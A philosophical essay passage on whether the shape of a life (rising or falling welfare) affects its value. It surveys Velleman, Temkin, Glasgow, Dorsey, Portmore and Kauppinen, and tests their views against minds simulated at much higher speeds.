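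LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* summarises Kahneman's account of one of the experiments. Participants read about Jen, an invented woman who never married or had children and was extremely happy until she died instantly in a car crash. Some read that she died at 30 and others at 60. In other versions she lived five years longer, and those years were pleasant but less so than the earlier ones. People rated her total happiness the same whether she died at 30 or 60, but the five additional years lowered their ratings.

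Five pleasant years at the end of Jen's life can't reduce its total happiness. People who said that they did were probably answering an easier question, such as how happy Jen typically was. But someone who thinks that her life would have been *better* without those years may believe, like Velleman, that a good ending can be worth more than additional welfare.

The peak-end rule alone would produce the usual judgments about rising and falling lives. The table applies it to Temkin's two lives and two variations.

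| Levels in successive twenty-year periods | Sum (level-years) | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 5,000 | 90 |
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 90 | 1,800 | 90 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 50 | 6,000 | 70 |

Someone who used the rule would rate the rising life much higher than the falling one, without noticing the rise or knowing anything about the story. But they would also rate the rising life no higher than a life that lasted only twenty years, and would think another twenty good years made it worse. Few people who prefer the rising life would want to defend those conclusions.

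Ross and Simonson (1991), in *Evaluations of pairs of experiences*, tested preferences about order more directly by asking people to compare sequences such as losing $15 and then winning $85 with the same two events in reverse. Seventy-three per cent thought they would be happier if the gain came last. An additivist can accept this result, because if people really would be happier, the order changes how much welfare they get.

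Hsee and Abelson found that people also respond to how quickly things get better or worse. This is some evidence that they care about trends, not only endings. However, Alaybek and colleagues found that trends had a weaker effect than peaks and endings. A rising sequence also always ends better than the same sequence in reverse, so people may prefer it for its ending. The experiments therefore leave it unclear how many people value a rise for its own sake.

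### What neglect of length implies

If people barely register length, additivists can use this to explain why most people would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's. People who rate thirty and sixty happy years alike are unlikely to give enough weight to 770,000 years. The experiments show that people might prefer Haydn's life even if it weren't better, though they don't show that the oyster's life is better.

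Neglect of length is just as much a problem for judgments about Simone's fast copy. Suppose someone reads her biography, learns that one copy lived it in 80 years and another in 29 days, and concludes that the two lives are equally good. The reader may have seen that both lives contain the same amount of experience, or may have paid attention to the events and ignored how long they take. When Jen died at 60 instead of 30, she had twice as much clock time and twice as much subjective time, but ratings of her life didn't change. People may therefore give equal ratings to lives that differ in subjective time, so judging the copies' lives equally good is weak evidence that subjective time is the right measure.

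The opposite judgment is no more reliable. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to affect people's judgments when an episode is much longer or shorter than they expected. A human life that lasts 29 days is far shorter than anyone expects, so people may notice its length, which they usually overlook, and think the life pitifully brief even though it contains eighty years of experience.

This scepticism has limits. Different people read about Jen's death at 30 and her death at 60, and it is hard to judge whether sixty years is a lot without something to compare it with. People who see two lives side by side have a better chance of noticing the difference. In some arguments about clock time and subjective time, such as Mogensen's case of the mind that feels a pain for one second or two, people need to attend only to duration. The experiments give us less reason to distrust those judgments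 than to distrust quick reactions to a whole biography.

### Feldman on hidden differences

Additivists also have philosophical reasons to distrust judgments about shape. Hersch and Weltman's *It's Not the Slope that Matters* reports a dilemma from Feldman's 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life*. If the people in the rising and falling lives notice which way their lives are going, one enjoys the rise and the other is unhappy about the decline, so the lives contain different amounts of pleasure. If they don't notice, it is hard to believe that the shape makes any difference to how well their lives go.

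Feldman suggests two mistakes that could make the rising life seem better. We may get more pleasure from thinking about it and confuse our pleasure with that of the person living it. Or we may think the world is better for containing such a life and wrongly conclude that the life is better for that person. He also allows that a rising life may be more worthy of pleasure than a falling one, so that it is better to enjoy a rising life than to get the same amount of pleasure from something else. But on that view, people benefit from enjoying the rise, not from the rise itself.

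The dilemma leaves out a third case. Two people might notice and care about the direction of their lives but still have equal amounts of pleasure, because the one in decline has other pleasures that make up for the disappointment. Velleman needs this case, and saying that the two lives must then be equally good just asserts additivity. Feldman is right, though, that the case is hard to imagine. Most of us can't picture a miserable old age after early triumphs without picturing regret, even if we are told that the sums already include it.

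### Two Benjamin Buttons

Hersch and Weltman think that people who prefer a rising life may not be making a mistake, because they may reasonably prefer something that usually accompanies a rise. They borrow F. Scott Fitzgerald's character Benjamin Button, who is born an old man and grows younger until he dies as a baby. They compare this Backwards Button with a Forwards Button who goes through the same stages in the normal order.

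Forwards Button gets 2 units of welfare in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button gets 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2. Both lives total 52 units. But after the first stage, Forwards Button still has 50 units to come and Backwards Button has 32. After the third stage, Forwards Button has 35 left and Backwards Button has 7. So anyone partway through either life would rather have Forwards Button's future.

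They want a better future, which doesn't have to make the whole life slope upwards. Suppose that after the third stage Backwards Button's luck changes and he gets 15 and then 20. His life is now V-shaped, with levels of 20, 15, 10, 15 and 20, and totals 80. Anyone in his position would be glad of the change, although his life ends no higher than it began. If Forwards Button had switched to the other path at the same point, his life would have totalled only 24.

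The V-shaped life shows that we can hope for improvement without valuing an upward slope. It doesn't rule out that a slope has some value, because the V-shaped life contains 28 more units than either original life, and someone who thinks that slopes matter a little can agree that the extra units matter more.

Hersch and Weltman's other explanation is that we prefer bad things to be behind us, like Parfit's hospital patient who hopes the intense pain was yesterday. At every point after the beginning, the worst parts of Forwards Button's life are in his past, while Backwards Button's are still to come. Someone who imagines living each life may therefore think that the order makes the life better, when it only makes the person's position at that moment look better.

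This could well explain how we feel about our own lives, but it fits less well when we judge someone else's life after it is over. At birth, both Buttons have 52 units ahead of them, and at death neither has anything left, so people who compare the two finished lives have no good future to prefer. And if Boonin is right that we care less about whether a pain is past or future when it belongs to someone we love, the preference for rising lives should weaken when we judge other people, and readers of Velleman's example are usually judging strangers.

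To show that order doesn't matter from the outside either, Hersch and Weltman imagine that someone tells you Button's life story but can't remember which Button it was. You learn that he succeeded at most things, had fulfilling relationships and was satisfied with what he had done, so you can already say a lot about how good his life was. They also discuss the film *Tenet*, in which two friends travel through time in opposite directions, so that the same events come near the beginning of the friendship for one and near its end for the other. These events are not obviously worth more to one friend than to the other. Both examples make it easier to believe that order is unimportant, but someone who disagrees can say that the forgetful storyteller has left out something we need to know.

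### What defenders of shape can keep

Glasgow, who thinks that losses are bad in themselves, points out that we regret them. Hersch and Weltman reply that we can also regret never having had something. Someone who misses out on a dream job may be bitterly disappointed even if their life never gets worse. Backwards Button loses the welfare he started with, but Forwards Button lacked the same amount when he was young. This reply is reasonable, but a defender of Glasgow can still think that having something and losing it is worse than waiting for it, even when the amounts are equal.

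Glasgow also suggests that the benefit of a better slope may never be large enough to justify additional pain. He would then not recommend the longer trial in cold water, or a miserable childhood for the sake of a steeper rise. Hersch and Weltman object that if the life with more total welfare is always better, the sum alone seems to determine which life is better. This objection goes too far, because even a very small benefit would make the rising life better when the sums are equal, and Velleman asks us to compare lives with equal sums. But if the benefit is so small, we should be less confident that we can detect it despite our biases towards good endings.

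A general reply is that a biased judgment can still be correct. People may use a crude rule about endings, and endings may also matter. The test is whether people still hold the judgment once they know about the rule. The student who muttered about the cold water seemed ready to give up the choice after thinking about it, but many philosophers still prefer the rising life after years of argument. Kauppinen thinks that at some point we can only point to two lives and ask, "Look, isn't this better for a person?" That is a reasonable place to stop if nothing else explains the judgment, but there are several other explanations for preferring lives that merely slope upwards.

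Defenders of narrative value have a stronger case, because some of their examples don't involve a slope. Hersch and Weltman grant that Backwards Button can't spend his life working towards achievements that come at its beginning. To keep the two lives equal, they suggest imagining a life of quiet contemplation or of teaching children. Order may well be irrelevant in such a life, but it could still matter in one that includes a long struggle and its reward.

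Velleman compares someone who learns from a misfortune with someone who learns from an encyclopedia instead. The first life seems better, and this judgment is also hard to explain away. Both people have the same welfare at every moment, so their lives have the same peaks, endings and slopes, and equally good futures at each point. Neither the peak-end rule nor a preference for good things ahead can explain the judgment. Feldman's worry still applies, because people who learn from a misfortune usually feel better about it, and we may be imagining this even though the example rules it out. To test the judgment, we should imagine that the encyclopedia reader has come to feel just as much at peace with the past. Anyone who still thinks that the lives differ in value has a reason to care about how events are related, even if the slope of a life is worth nothing.

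## How speed changes the value of a life's shape

Suppose shape does matter, so that a rising life is better than a falling one with the same total welfare. Simone and her fast copy have identical welfare curves when we plot them against subjective time. When we plot them against clock time, the copy's curve is just as high but k times narrower. Only some features of a curve depend on its width, so the effect of speed depends on which features make a shape good.

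### What happens to the curve

As before, Simone's level at age t is w(t), her copy's level at clock time t is w(kt), and their lives last T and L = T/k years.

On the clock, the sum falls from V to V/k. The net gain, which is the final level minus the first, stays the same:

w(kL) − w(0) = w(T) − w(0)

The copy also reaches the same peak as Simone, and every rise and fall is just as large. But the copy goes through these changes in less clock time, so her curve is k times as steep.

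The sum shrinks even more if we weight each moment by the person's age in clock years. Every stretch of the copy's life is k times shorter than Simone's, and it also comes when she is k times younger:

∫₀ᴸ t w(kt) dt = (1/k²) ∫₀ᵀ s w(s) ds

| Quantity | Unit | In the sped-up life, by the clock | In the sped-up life, in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | level-years | divided by k | unchanged |
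| Average level | levels | unchanged | unchanged |
| Net gain | levels | unchanged | unchanged |
| Total rise and total fall | levels | unchanged | unchanged |
| Peak and final level | levels | unchanged | unchanged |
| Average slope | levels per year | multiplied by k | unchanged |
| Sum weighted by age | level-years × years | divided by k² | unchanged |
| Sum weighted by the fraction of life already lived | level-years | divided by k | unchanged |

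We can tell from a quantity's units how it changes when a life runs k times faster. A quantity measured in welfare levels stays the same, one in level-years is divided by k, and one in levels per year is multiplied by k. A theory runs into problems when it combines quantities that scale differently.

### A life that is good at every moment but bad overall

The simplest formula for Glasgow's and Kamm's view adds c level-years to the sum for each level of net gain and subtracts the same amount for each level of net loss.

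Temkin's two lives, one rising from 10 to 90 and the other falling from 90 to 10, each total 5,000 level-years. Shape made a large difference when c was 10. If c is only 1, the rising life is worth 5,000 + 80 = 5,080 and the falling life 5,000 − 80 = 4,920, so shape is little more than a tie-breaker.

If both lives run at k = 1,000 and we sum over clock time, each lasts 36.5 days and sums to 5 level-years, but the gain and the loss are still 80 levels. The rising life is worth 5 + 80 = 85. The falling life is worth 5 − 80 = −75, although the same experiences were worth 4,920 at human speed. The formula therefore implies that the person in the falling life would have been better off never existing, even though she is never below level 10 and her life is good at every moment.

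The falling life is worth zero when 5,000/k = 80, or k = 62.5. At that speed it lasts 1.6 years, and at higher speeds it counts as a bad life.

Under the formula, speeding up a miserable life can also make it a good one. Suppose someone spends twenty years each at −90, −70, −50, −30 and −10. At human speed her life is worth −5,000 + 80 = −4,920. At k = 1,000 it is worth −5 + 80 = 75, although she is badly off from beginning to end. On the clock measure alone, speeding up a miserable life makes it less bad but never good.

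Speeding up two lives by the same factor can change which one is better. At normal speed, a hundred years at a constant level of 60 total 6,000, compared with 5,080 for the rising life. The rising life is better when k is above 12.5, and at k = 1,000 it totals 85, compared with 6 for the constant life.

Even at human speed, the formula allows a life to be good at every moment and bad overall if c is large enough. For the falling life, c would have to exceed 62.5 years, and few people would think that dropping one level is as bad as spending 62.5 years one level lower. At high speeds, even a modest c has this effect. Temkin doesn't have to defend the formula, because he thinks that adding up moments is often a deeply implausible way to value a whole life.

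*It's Not the Slope that Matters* gives an example that offers another test of the formula. A genie offers to change your past by replacing five years of suffering with five years of happiness. If you are happy now, it would be strange to refuse just to keep your upward slope from being flattened. Suppose you spent your first five years at −10 and have been at +10 ever since. With c = 1, accepting adds 5 × 20 = 100 level-years to your sum and loses you a bonus of 20, so you should accept. But at k = 1,000, the happier childhood adds only 0.1 level-years in clock time while the lost bonus is still 20, so the formula implies that the fast copy should keep her miserable childhood.

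### Which year is c?

We can't add a gain of 80 levels to 5,000 level-years, just as we can't add 80 metres to 5,000 square metres. Multiplying the gain by c solves this because c is a length of time. If c is one year, rising by one level is worth as much as spending a year one level higher. At human speed, clock years and subjective years are the same length, but for a fast mind we need to specify which one c uses, because a clock year contains k subjective years.

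At k = 1,000 there are four possible answers for Temkin's two lives:

| Time used for the sum | Length of c | Rising life | Falling life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | One subjective year | 5,080 | 4,920 |
| Clock | One subjective year | 5.08 | 4.92 |
| Clock | One clock year | 85 | −75 |
| Subjective | One clock year | 85,000 | −75,000 |

The falling life comes out bad whenever c is a clock year, even if we sum welfare over subjective time. Summing over subjective time avoids this only if c is also a subjective year. Someone who sums over clock time can avoid it too, by letting c shrink as the mind gets faster.

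It is easy to arrive at the combination in the last row by accident, even if it may look like one nobody would choose. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* quotes Kamm's complaint that in a declining life our total increases but "the per-unit amount decreases". Suppose the unit is a clock hour. If welfare builds up in subjective time, a mind at k = 1,000 gets a thousand times as much welfare per clock hour, so the rising life goes from 10,000 to 90,000 instead of from 10 to 90. This gain of 80,000 levels gives the 85,000 in the table.

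Measuring gains per clock hour also has a strange consequence for a mind that changes speed. Suppose someone lives at a constant welfare level of 50, and halfway through her life engineers make her ten times faster. Her welfare per clock hour jumps from 50 to 500. Kamm would have to count this as a huge improvement, though the person herself would feel no change. Measuring per unit of experience would be better, since her level would then stay at 50 throughout.

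*It's Not the Slope that Matters* quotes Glasgow's proposal that the value of a shape is always less than the difference in level between its first and last moments. For Temkin's lives that difference is 80 levels, but we can't compare it with a sum of welfare over time until we choose a unit of time. If the limit is 80 level-years, it allows a penalty of 79 level-years, which still makes the falling life bad at k = 1,000. If the limit is 80 level-days, the falling life can't come out bad at k = 1,000, but it can above about k = 22,800, when it lasts less than 1.6 days.

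The right unit may be a single moment of experience. The copy's moments are k times shorter than Simone's by the clock, so the bonus would shrink along with the sum. But shape would then matter only when two lives were otherwise almost exactly equal. If a human moment lasts a tenth of a second, the limit for Temkin's lives is 8 level-seconds, compared with a sum of about 158 billion.

### The lost weekend

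The problem with c arises even without fast minds. Dorsey compares two weekends. In the "lost weekend", he enjoys watching football on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and recovers slightly on Sunday. In the "found weekend", he starts with a hangover on Friday and enjoys the football on Sunday. Dorsey thinks neither weekend is better, and uses this to argue against the view that a rise in welfare is good in itself. According to Dorsey, Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better.

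Suppose the days of the lost weekend are at levels 60, −10 and 10. They sum to 60 level-days, or about 0.16 level-years. The weekend ends 50 levels lower than it began, so if c is one year, the penalty is 50 level-years, which makes the weekend about as bad as ten months at −60. In a whole life, recovering on Monday would cancel the penalty, but that doesn't help us judge the weekend on its own. So anyone who applies the formula to short episodes needs a c that is very small or that depends on the episode's length.

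We could make c a fixed fraction of the episode, say a hundredth. The penalty for the lost weekend is then 1.5 level-days, which is much more believable. For Temkin's lives, c is one year at human speed and a thousandth of a year at k = 1,000, so the falling life stays good at any speed. But under this proposal, an extra year that is slightly good can make a life worse just by making it longer. Suppose a woman has fallen by 80 levels and now lives at +0.5. Another year at that level adds 0.5 to her sum, but it also lengthens c by a hundredth of a year, which adds 0.8 to the penalty for her decline.

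Dorsey observes that preferring gains to losses becomes less plausible over short periods. To answer the objection that shape might matter only in whole lives, he imagines people who come into existence on Friday and vanish on Sunday. One reviewer doubted that three days could be a life, any more than three pages of a novel could be a story. Dorsey replied that such a life would not have much of a story but could certainly have a shape.

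For a fast mind, a period can be short in clock time but long in subjective time. At about k = 9,700, Simone's eighty subjective years would fit into a weekend. If a rise in welfare from childhood to old age still matters in that life, and a rise from Friday to Sunday doesn't matter in an ordinary one, then whether a period is long enough for shape to matter depends on how much experience it contains. That would be a reason to measure c in subjective time.

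### How quickly welfare rises

Glasgow says that the slope of a life depends on how fast welfare changes as well as how much. Hsee and Abelson's finding that people respond to the speed of improvement fits this, though in ordinary life a change that is faster by the clock is also faster in experience.

If the rate matters by the clock, fast minds have extraordinarily steep lives. Temkin's rising life gains 80 levels in a hundred years, an average of 0.8 levels per year. At k = 1,000 it gains 800 levels per year. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the average slope, and we set it at 80 level-years for a life at human speed. The rising life is then worth

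5,000/k + 80k

The rising life's value is 5,080 at human speed. It falls to about 1,265 at k = 7.9 and then rises without limit, reaching 5,080 again at k = 62.5 and 80,005 at k = 1,000. The falling life would become bad at k = 7.9, when it still lasts more than twelve years.

A less extreme way to count the rate is to suppose that people benefit at each moment in proportion to how fast their welfare is rising. In clock time, the copy benefits k times as much at each moment but for a kth of the time, so her total benefit is the same as Simone's. Adding up the slope over a whole life gives the net gain, so this view brings back the earlier formula, including the question of which year c is.

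Someone who cares about the rate could measure it in subjective time, which leaves the slope unchanged. This also fits Glasgow's reasons for thinking that losses are bad, which appeal to the regret and disappointment we feel about them. The fast copy feels these just as Simone does. When Simone's business fails after ten years, her copy's fails after ten years of experience, and the loss seems no more sudden to the copy.

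Glasgow also allows for a version of the view on which very small or brief changes don't count. This version again requires choosing how to measure time. If a change must last at least a day of clock time to count, then nothing that happens to a copy who lives through Simone's eighty years in 42 minutes counts, so the copy's life has no valuable shape.

### Later years and last years

Michael Slote's idea that later goods count for more leads to a different result, because speed can make the effect of shape almost disappear. Suppose the weight of a moment starts at 1 and grows by 0.01 per clock year, so that it doubles over a century. At human speed, Temkin's rising life is worth about 8,300 and the falling life about 6,700. At k = 1,000, they are worth about 5.003 and 5.002, which are nearly equal because the fast lives end before the weight has grown much.

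But Slote's remarks about the prime of life suggest a weight that depends on a person's stage of life. Fletcher explains that Slote uses "prime of life" to mean the biological stage of full development, not the middle years of a lifespan. The copy's simulated body reaches this stage k times sooner, so the weight for each stage also applies k times sooner. If the five periods have weights from 0.8 to 1.2, as before, the lives are worth 5,400 and 4,600 at human speed, and 5.4 and 4.6 at k = 1,000.

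Dorsey concedes that Slote might see no difference between the two weekends, because Friday and Sunday don't belong to different stages of a life. That reason doesn't apply to the fast copy, whose whole life takes only a weekend, since she is a child on Friday and an old woman on Sunday.

Fletcher holds that a person's level at the end of life counts for more than at any other time. An instant has no duration, so to include this in a sum we need to say how long the end is or how much extra weight it gets. If the last year counts double, Temkin's rising life is worth 5,090 and the falling life 5,010. At k = 1,000, each life lasts only 36.5 days, so if we mean the last clock year, the whole life counts double. Both lives are then worth 10, and the good ending makes no difference.

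Fletcher also gives an example of two lives cut short by misfortune in early adulthood. One goes from a deprived childhood to early triumphs, and the other from a blissful childhood to deprivation. The improving life still seems better to him. If he is right, a valuable shape doesn't require a full human lifespan. But both lives are short in both kinds of time, so the example doesn't show which kind determines where the end of a life begins.

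### Shape inside the moments

On Dorsey's proposal, relations between events change how well off someone is at a moment, and lifetime welfare is still a sum. Raising every level of the rising life by 0.8 and lowering every level of the falling life by 0.8 gives the same totals as before at human speed, 5,080 and 4,920. At k = 1,000, the totals are 5.08 and 4.92 measured in clock time, because each adjustment lasts only as long as the moments it applies to. The lowest level in the falling life is now 9.2, so no increase in speed can make its sum negative.

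This works only if the change to each level doesn't depend on speed. In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Campbell argues that one kind of shape can be good or bad for us at particular moments, and he thinks a steeper decline can do more harm. If the falling life loses 0.8 from every level because it declines by 0.8 levels per year, then at k = 1,000 it declines by 800 levels per year and should lose 800 from every level. Over 36.5 days that loss totals 80 level-years, so the life is again worth −75. Campbell can avoid this result by measuring steepness in subjective time.

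Hersch and Weltman's atomism is less exposed to the problem, because much of what they add to momentary welfare depends on how the present relates to the past a person remembers and the future she can expect. In their example, an actor named Val struggles for about 25 years before winning an Academy Award. At k = 1,000, the wait lasts about nine days by the clock, but Val remembers 25 years of auditions and rejections. If those memories are what make the award more valuable, it should raise Val's level of welfare as much as it would at human speed.

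Dorsey says that his view and Velleman's can rank all lives in the same order. This can still be true of fast lives, but only if both views treat speed the same way. Brown distinguishes between relations that improve a life by improving its moments and relations that improve it directly. If welfare is measured in clock time, improvements to moments automatically shrink as the moments get shorter. A direct improvement of 80 level-years might not shrink, in which case the two views would disagree about whether Temkin's falling life is worth living at k = 1,000.

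Velleman is not committed to a fixed bonus. In *Well-Being and Time*, he first suggests that learning from a misfortune cancels the loss. Five years at 20 levels below normal loses 100 level-years, and redeeming the misfortune restores them. At k = 1,000, the loss and the restoration are both 0.1 level-years in clock time, so c isn't needed. But Velleman immediately corrects himself, saying that a misfortune's effect depends on its importance to the story, not on how it changes welfare at each moment. The copy's misfortune is as important in her story as Simone's is in hers, but this doesn't tell us how to weigh it against a sum that is now a thousand times smaller.

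The same question arises for Kauppinen, who calculates the narrative value of an event by multiplying three things:

- how much the event contributes to the person's goals
- how valuable those goals are
- how far the person deserves to succeed because of what she has done

He then adds up the values of the events without multiplying each by how long it takes, so a simulation that speeds up Simone's whole world leaves the narrative value of her life unchanged. Speed would cause no problem if only narrative value counted, but Kauppinen thinks that pleasures and other goods of the moment matter too. If we measure those goods by clock time and add a narrative value that doesn't change with speed, a failed project can outweigh a lifetime of happiness when the life is fast enough.

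### What a defender of shape can accept

It seems reasonable to require that speeding up a life that is good at every moment does not make it bad, and that speeding up two lives by the same factor does not change which is better. The table shows which accounts of shape meet these requirements, using the clock measure throughout.

| How shape counts | Rising and falling life at human speed | Rising and falling life at k = 1,000 |
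|---|---|---|
| One clock year per level of net gain | 5,080 and 4,920 | 85 and −75 |
| Bonus proportional to clock slope | 5,080 and 4,920 | 80,005 and −79,995 |
| Extra weight for each clock year of age | 8,300 and 6,700 | 5.003 and 5.002 |
| Last clock year counts double | 5,090 and 5,010 | 10 and 10 |
| Weight by stage of life | 5,400 and 4,600 | 5.4 and 4.6 |
| Fixed change to the level of each moment | 5,080 and 4,920 | 5.08 and 4.92 |

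The first two accounts fail both requirements. Giving extra weight to clock age can change the order of two lives, though it never makes a good life bad. On that account, a century at a constant 55 is worth 8,250, slightly less than the rising life. At k = 1,000 it is worth about 5.5, more than the rising life at the same speed. Doubling the last clock year also fails to preserve the order, since a life that was better than another can become only equal to it when both are sped up.

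Weighting by stage of life and adding a fixed amount to each moment both meet the requirements, because the effect of shape shrinks in the same proportion as the sum. A bonus for gains also meets them if c is a subjective year. If we measure everything in subjective time, every account in the table meets them, because speed then changes nothing.

Someone might reject the second requirement by saying that pleasures matter less when they are brief but an improvement matters just as much however quickly it comes, so shape becomes more important in fast lives. This position is consistent and might appeal to someone who measures lives by clock time but can't believe that the fast copy's life is worth only a thousandth of Simone's. If the copy's life improves, a fixed bonus makes it worth much more than that. But if her life declines, the bonus becomes a penalty, and she would have been better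 off never existing even if she was happy every day. It is easier to believe that subjective time is the right measure than to accept this.

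## Stories and projects in a life faster than its surroundings

On narrative views, how good a life is depends partly on how its events are related, such as whether someone's work led to her success and whether she had anyone to share it with. A welfare curve doesn't show these things. On these views, then, a fast mind that lives among equally fast people and one that is alone in a slow world may have the same curve but not equally good lives.

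### Efforts that pay off

In an example from Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*, the first ten years of your marriage are unhappy. You might then divorce, remarry happily, and regard those ten years as wasted. Or the marriage might mature, and you might come to see the early troubles as the foundation of your happiness. Velleman supposes that you are equally well off from day to day in either case, but he thinks it is better if the marriage matures, because a failed relationship spoils the story of a life in a way that early troubles don't.

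Velleman argues that fulfilling your old wish for the marriage to work isn't the only thing that makes this life better. He supposes that you also had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, but never acted on it during the ten years. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the ending that rewards your efforts. A desire theorist could reply that wishes count for more when people act on them, but then effort matters on that theory too.

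Velleman also imagines a politician whose years of toil end either when he wins high office or when he wins the lottery and retires young. Either ending might raise his welfare by the same amount at each moment, but office would reward his work, while the lottery would make it superfluous. Likewise, Velleman thinks a lesson redeems a misfortune only if the person learned it from the misfortune and not from an encyclopedia. In both cases, the later good has to result from the earlier struggle, not just follow it.

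Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, gives a more controlled example. Hal and Ian each marry a school sweetheart, struggle for ten miserable years to save the marriage, divorce, and then have ten happy years with a second wife. Hal's second marriage succeeds largely because of what he learned in the first, while Ian learned nothing useful in his first and his second succeeds for other reasons. The two lives contain the same pleasures, efforts and achievements in the same order, yet Hal's seems better.

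Portmore explains this with the "Not-for-Naught View", which holds that it is good for us if our sacrifices turn out not to have been in vain. This benefit can at most make up for the sacrifice, so nobody has a reason to suffer just to redeem the suffering later. A fixed bonus for rising welfare has no such limit, which is why it implied that some early misery would improve a life.

Kauppinen, in *Meaningfulness and Time*, argues that a life can make a good story even if it gets worse over time. James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after a drug deal goes wrong and spends a decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife. Joan grows up rich, becomes a doctor and founds a clinic for the poor in Africa. Soldiers destroy it, and she ends up in a dull, badly paid night job treating traumatised refugees. Kauppinen stipulates that Joan's life contains as much happiness as James's, in the opposite order.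 He thinks Joan's life is better because she attempted something difficult and worthwhile, and her experiences help her care for the refugees.

This judgment is harder to agree with than the one about Hal and Ian. Kauppinen tells us to ignore the good Joan does for other people, but a clinic for the poor is hard to ignore, and we may be admiring her life instead of judging how good it was for her.

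### What the story has to contain

Kauppinen thinks a life is meaningful to the extent that it merits feelings such as pride and admiration. A project adds more meaning if its goal is valuable, the person has made that goal her own, the work challenges her abilities, and nobody could easily take her place. It also adds more if she succeeds and changes for the better.

A whole life also needs coherence, meaning that earlier activities make later ones more valuable or successful. In one of Kauppinen's examples of what to avoid, a visiting professor teaches the same courses year after year in one temporary post after another. In another, a visiting professor leaves to become a nurse and then a business reporter, and carries nothing over from one job to the next. Kauppinen doesn't recommend devoting a whole life to a single goal either, because everything would depend on reaching it, and even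 finding a partner would have to serve it.

Portmore is more interested in what people give up. Two Olympic athletes, Fred and Greg, train equally hard. Fred loves training and has nobody at home to miss, while Greg dislikes it and misses his wife and children. Portmore thinks Greg has more to gain from a medal, because the sacrifice behind a success, not the effort, makes it worth more. If effort counted in itself, we would have a reason to read one great author instead of another merely because getting the books took more trips to the library.

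In her National Humanities Center essay *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), Connie Rosati uses the name "narrativity thesis" for the claim that a life's welfare value depends partly on its narrative unity. In *The story of a life* (2013), she argues that thinking of our lives as stories can add to the other good things in them by supporting our sense of our own worth as people in charge of our lives.

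### When everything speeds up together

In Mogensen's example, the engineers recorded only Simone's nervous system. If her copy's surroundings are a playback, her business will fail whatever she does, and there is no husband who could have acted differently. Portmore says people achieve a goal only if their own efforts help bring it about, so the copy would achieve nothing outside her own head. The same would be true of a playback at human speed, so to isolate the effect of speed on a story, we have to imagine a whole community of minds running k times faster, along with everything they deal with.

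Suppose that a politician in this community wins office after twenty subjective years of work.

1. Speeding up shortens the time between any two events but never swaps them. The struggle still comes before the success.
2. Every event still has the same kind of cause. If canvassing would have won the election at human speed, it wins this one.
3. The fast politician has the same thoughts and setbacks, and misses the same number of evenings at home.
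4. So the victory is as much a reward for effort, and redeems as much of what he gave up.
5. He remembers his mistakes just as well and has as many chances to use what he learned from them.
6. Any value that depends only on order, effort, reward and learning is therefore the same at every speed.

Someone who measures effort in clock hours will reject the fourth step, because twenty years of canvassing now takes about a week. On that view, though, the politician could have made his victory worth more by running the whole community more slowly. This is at least as hard to believe as the claim that extra trips to the library make reading more worthwhile.

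Sacrifice is less simple, because Portmore measures it by how much welfare someone gives up. On the clock measure, the welfare Greg gives up for his medal shrinks by a factor of k, but so do the maximum welfare the medal can restore and the value of the rest of his life. So speeding up a good life never makes it bad, as with Velleman's redeemed misfortunes.

Kauppinen also wants achievements to last beyond a person's life. A discovery that the fast community uses for three hundred subjective years lasts less than four months by the clock. It still helps as many generations, so making it seems no less valuable.

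### One fast mind in a slow world

Now suppose that only one mind runs at k = 1,000. For this mind, the length of a delay in subjective time is

subjective wait = k × clock delay

| Delay by the clock | Wait for the fast mind |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 week |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |
| 4 years | 4,000 years |

If she lives for eighty subjective years, her life ends after 29 calendar days. Someone who answers her messages once a day will send her 29 replies in her lifetime.

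A project that needs H hours of her own work and D hours of waiting takes H + kD subjective hours if she can't do the work while she waits. If she spends 2,000 hours writing a novel and an editor takes a week to read it, the wait would be about a twelfth as long as the writing at human speed, but at k = 1,000 it is 84 times as long.

A sped-up person couldn't live many of the stories that narrative views praise. The best of the four lives that Kauppinen describes belongs to Maria, who rises from a lower-middle-class family to become a leading biochemist. If each experiment took a day, a sped-up Maria could do only 29 in her lifetime. A sped-up politician couldn't live from one election to the next, and ten years of a human spouse's life would last ten thousand years for her. A sped-up person could still learn from her mistakes, and she could do mathematics, compose music or read anything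 already on her computer without waiting for anybody.

Friendship with ordinary humans would be thin. Suppose a friend talks with her for an hour every week and speaks half the time, at 150 words a minute. Her eighty years pass in about four of the friend's weeks, so they have four conversations and she hears 18,000 words. If the friend takes ten minutes to describe a bad day, she spends a week of her own time listening.

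This matters for Kauppinen because friends give our activities a point. A friend's sorrow gives us a reason to help, and we can give the people who love us things that no one else can. He thinks that someone with only impersonal relationships, like the one between a customer and a shop assistant, is easy to replace.

Nora and Paul are fast minds who each live for eighty subjective years at k = 1,000. Nora lives in a fast community. Her marriage is unhappy for ten years and then matures. Paul lives alone among humans. He spends ten years courting a woman who answers once a day, gets three replies, gives up, and later finds contentment in chess problems and music. We assume they are equally well off at every moment, counting only goods such as happiness and knowledge.

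Nora's and Paul's lives have equal sums of welfare, in both clock time and subjective time, and equal peaks, endings and slopes. Yet Velleman would have reason to rank Nora's life higher, because her efforts achieved something and Paul's did not. Dorsey could reach the same ranking by saying that Nora's good moments are better than they look in isolation.

The comparison between Paul and Nora is less secure than the one between Hal and Ian, because it is hard to imagine Paul without imagining him lonely, even though he is as happy as Nora in the example. Narrative views also don't always favour company. A solitary fast mathematician who builds each proof on the last may have a more coherent life than an idle heir in a fast community. Kauppinen says that relationships are essential to meaning, but he makes an exception for great solitary artists.

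Paul's trouble also depends on his being unable to slow down. A mind made of software might pause until a reply arrived, or run at human speed during conversations. In Hanson's imagined economy, where the typical em runs at k = 1,000, most fast minds could find others running at their own speed.

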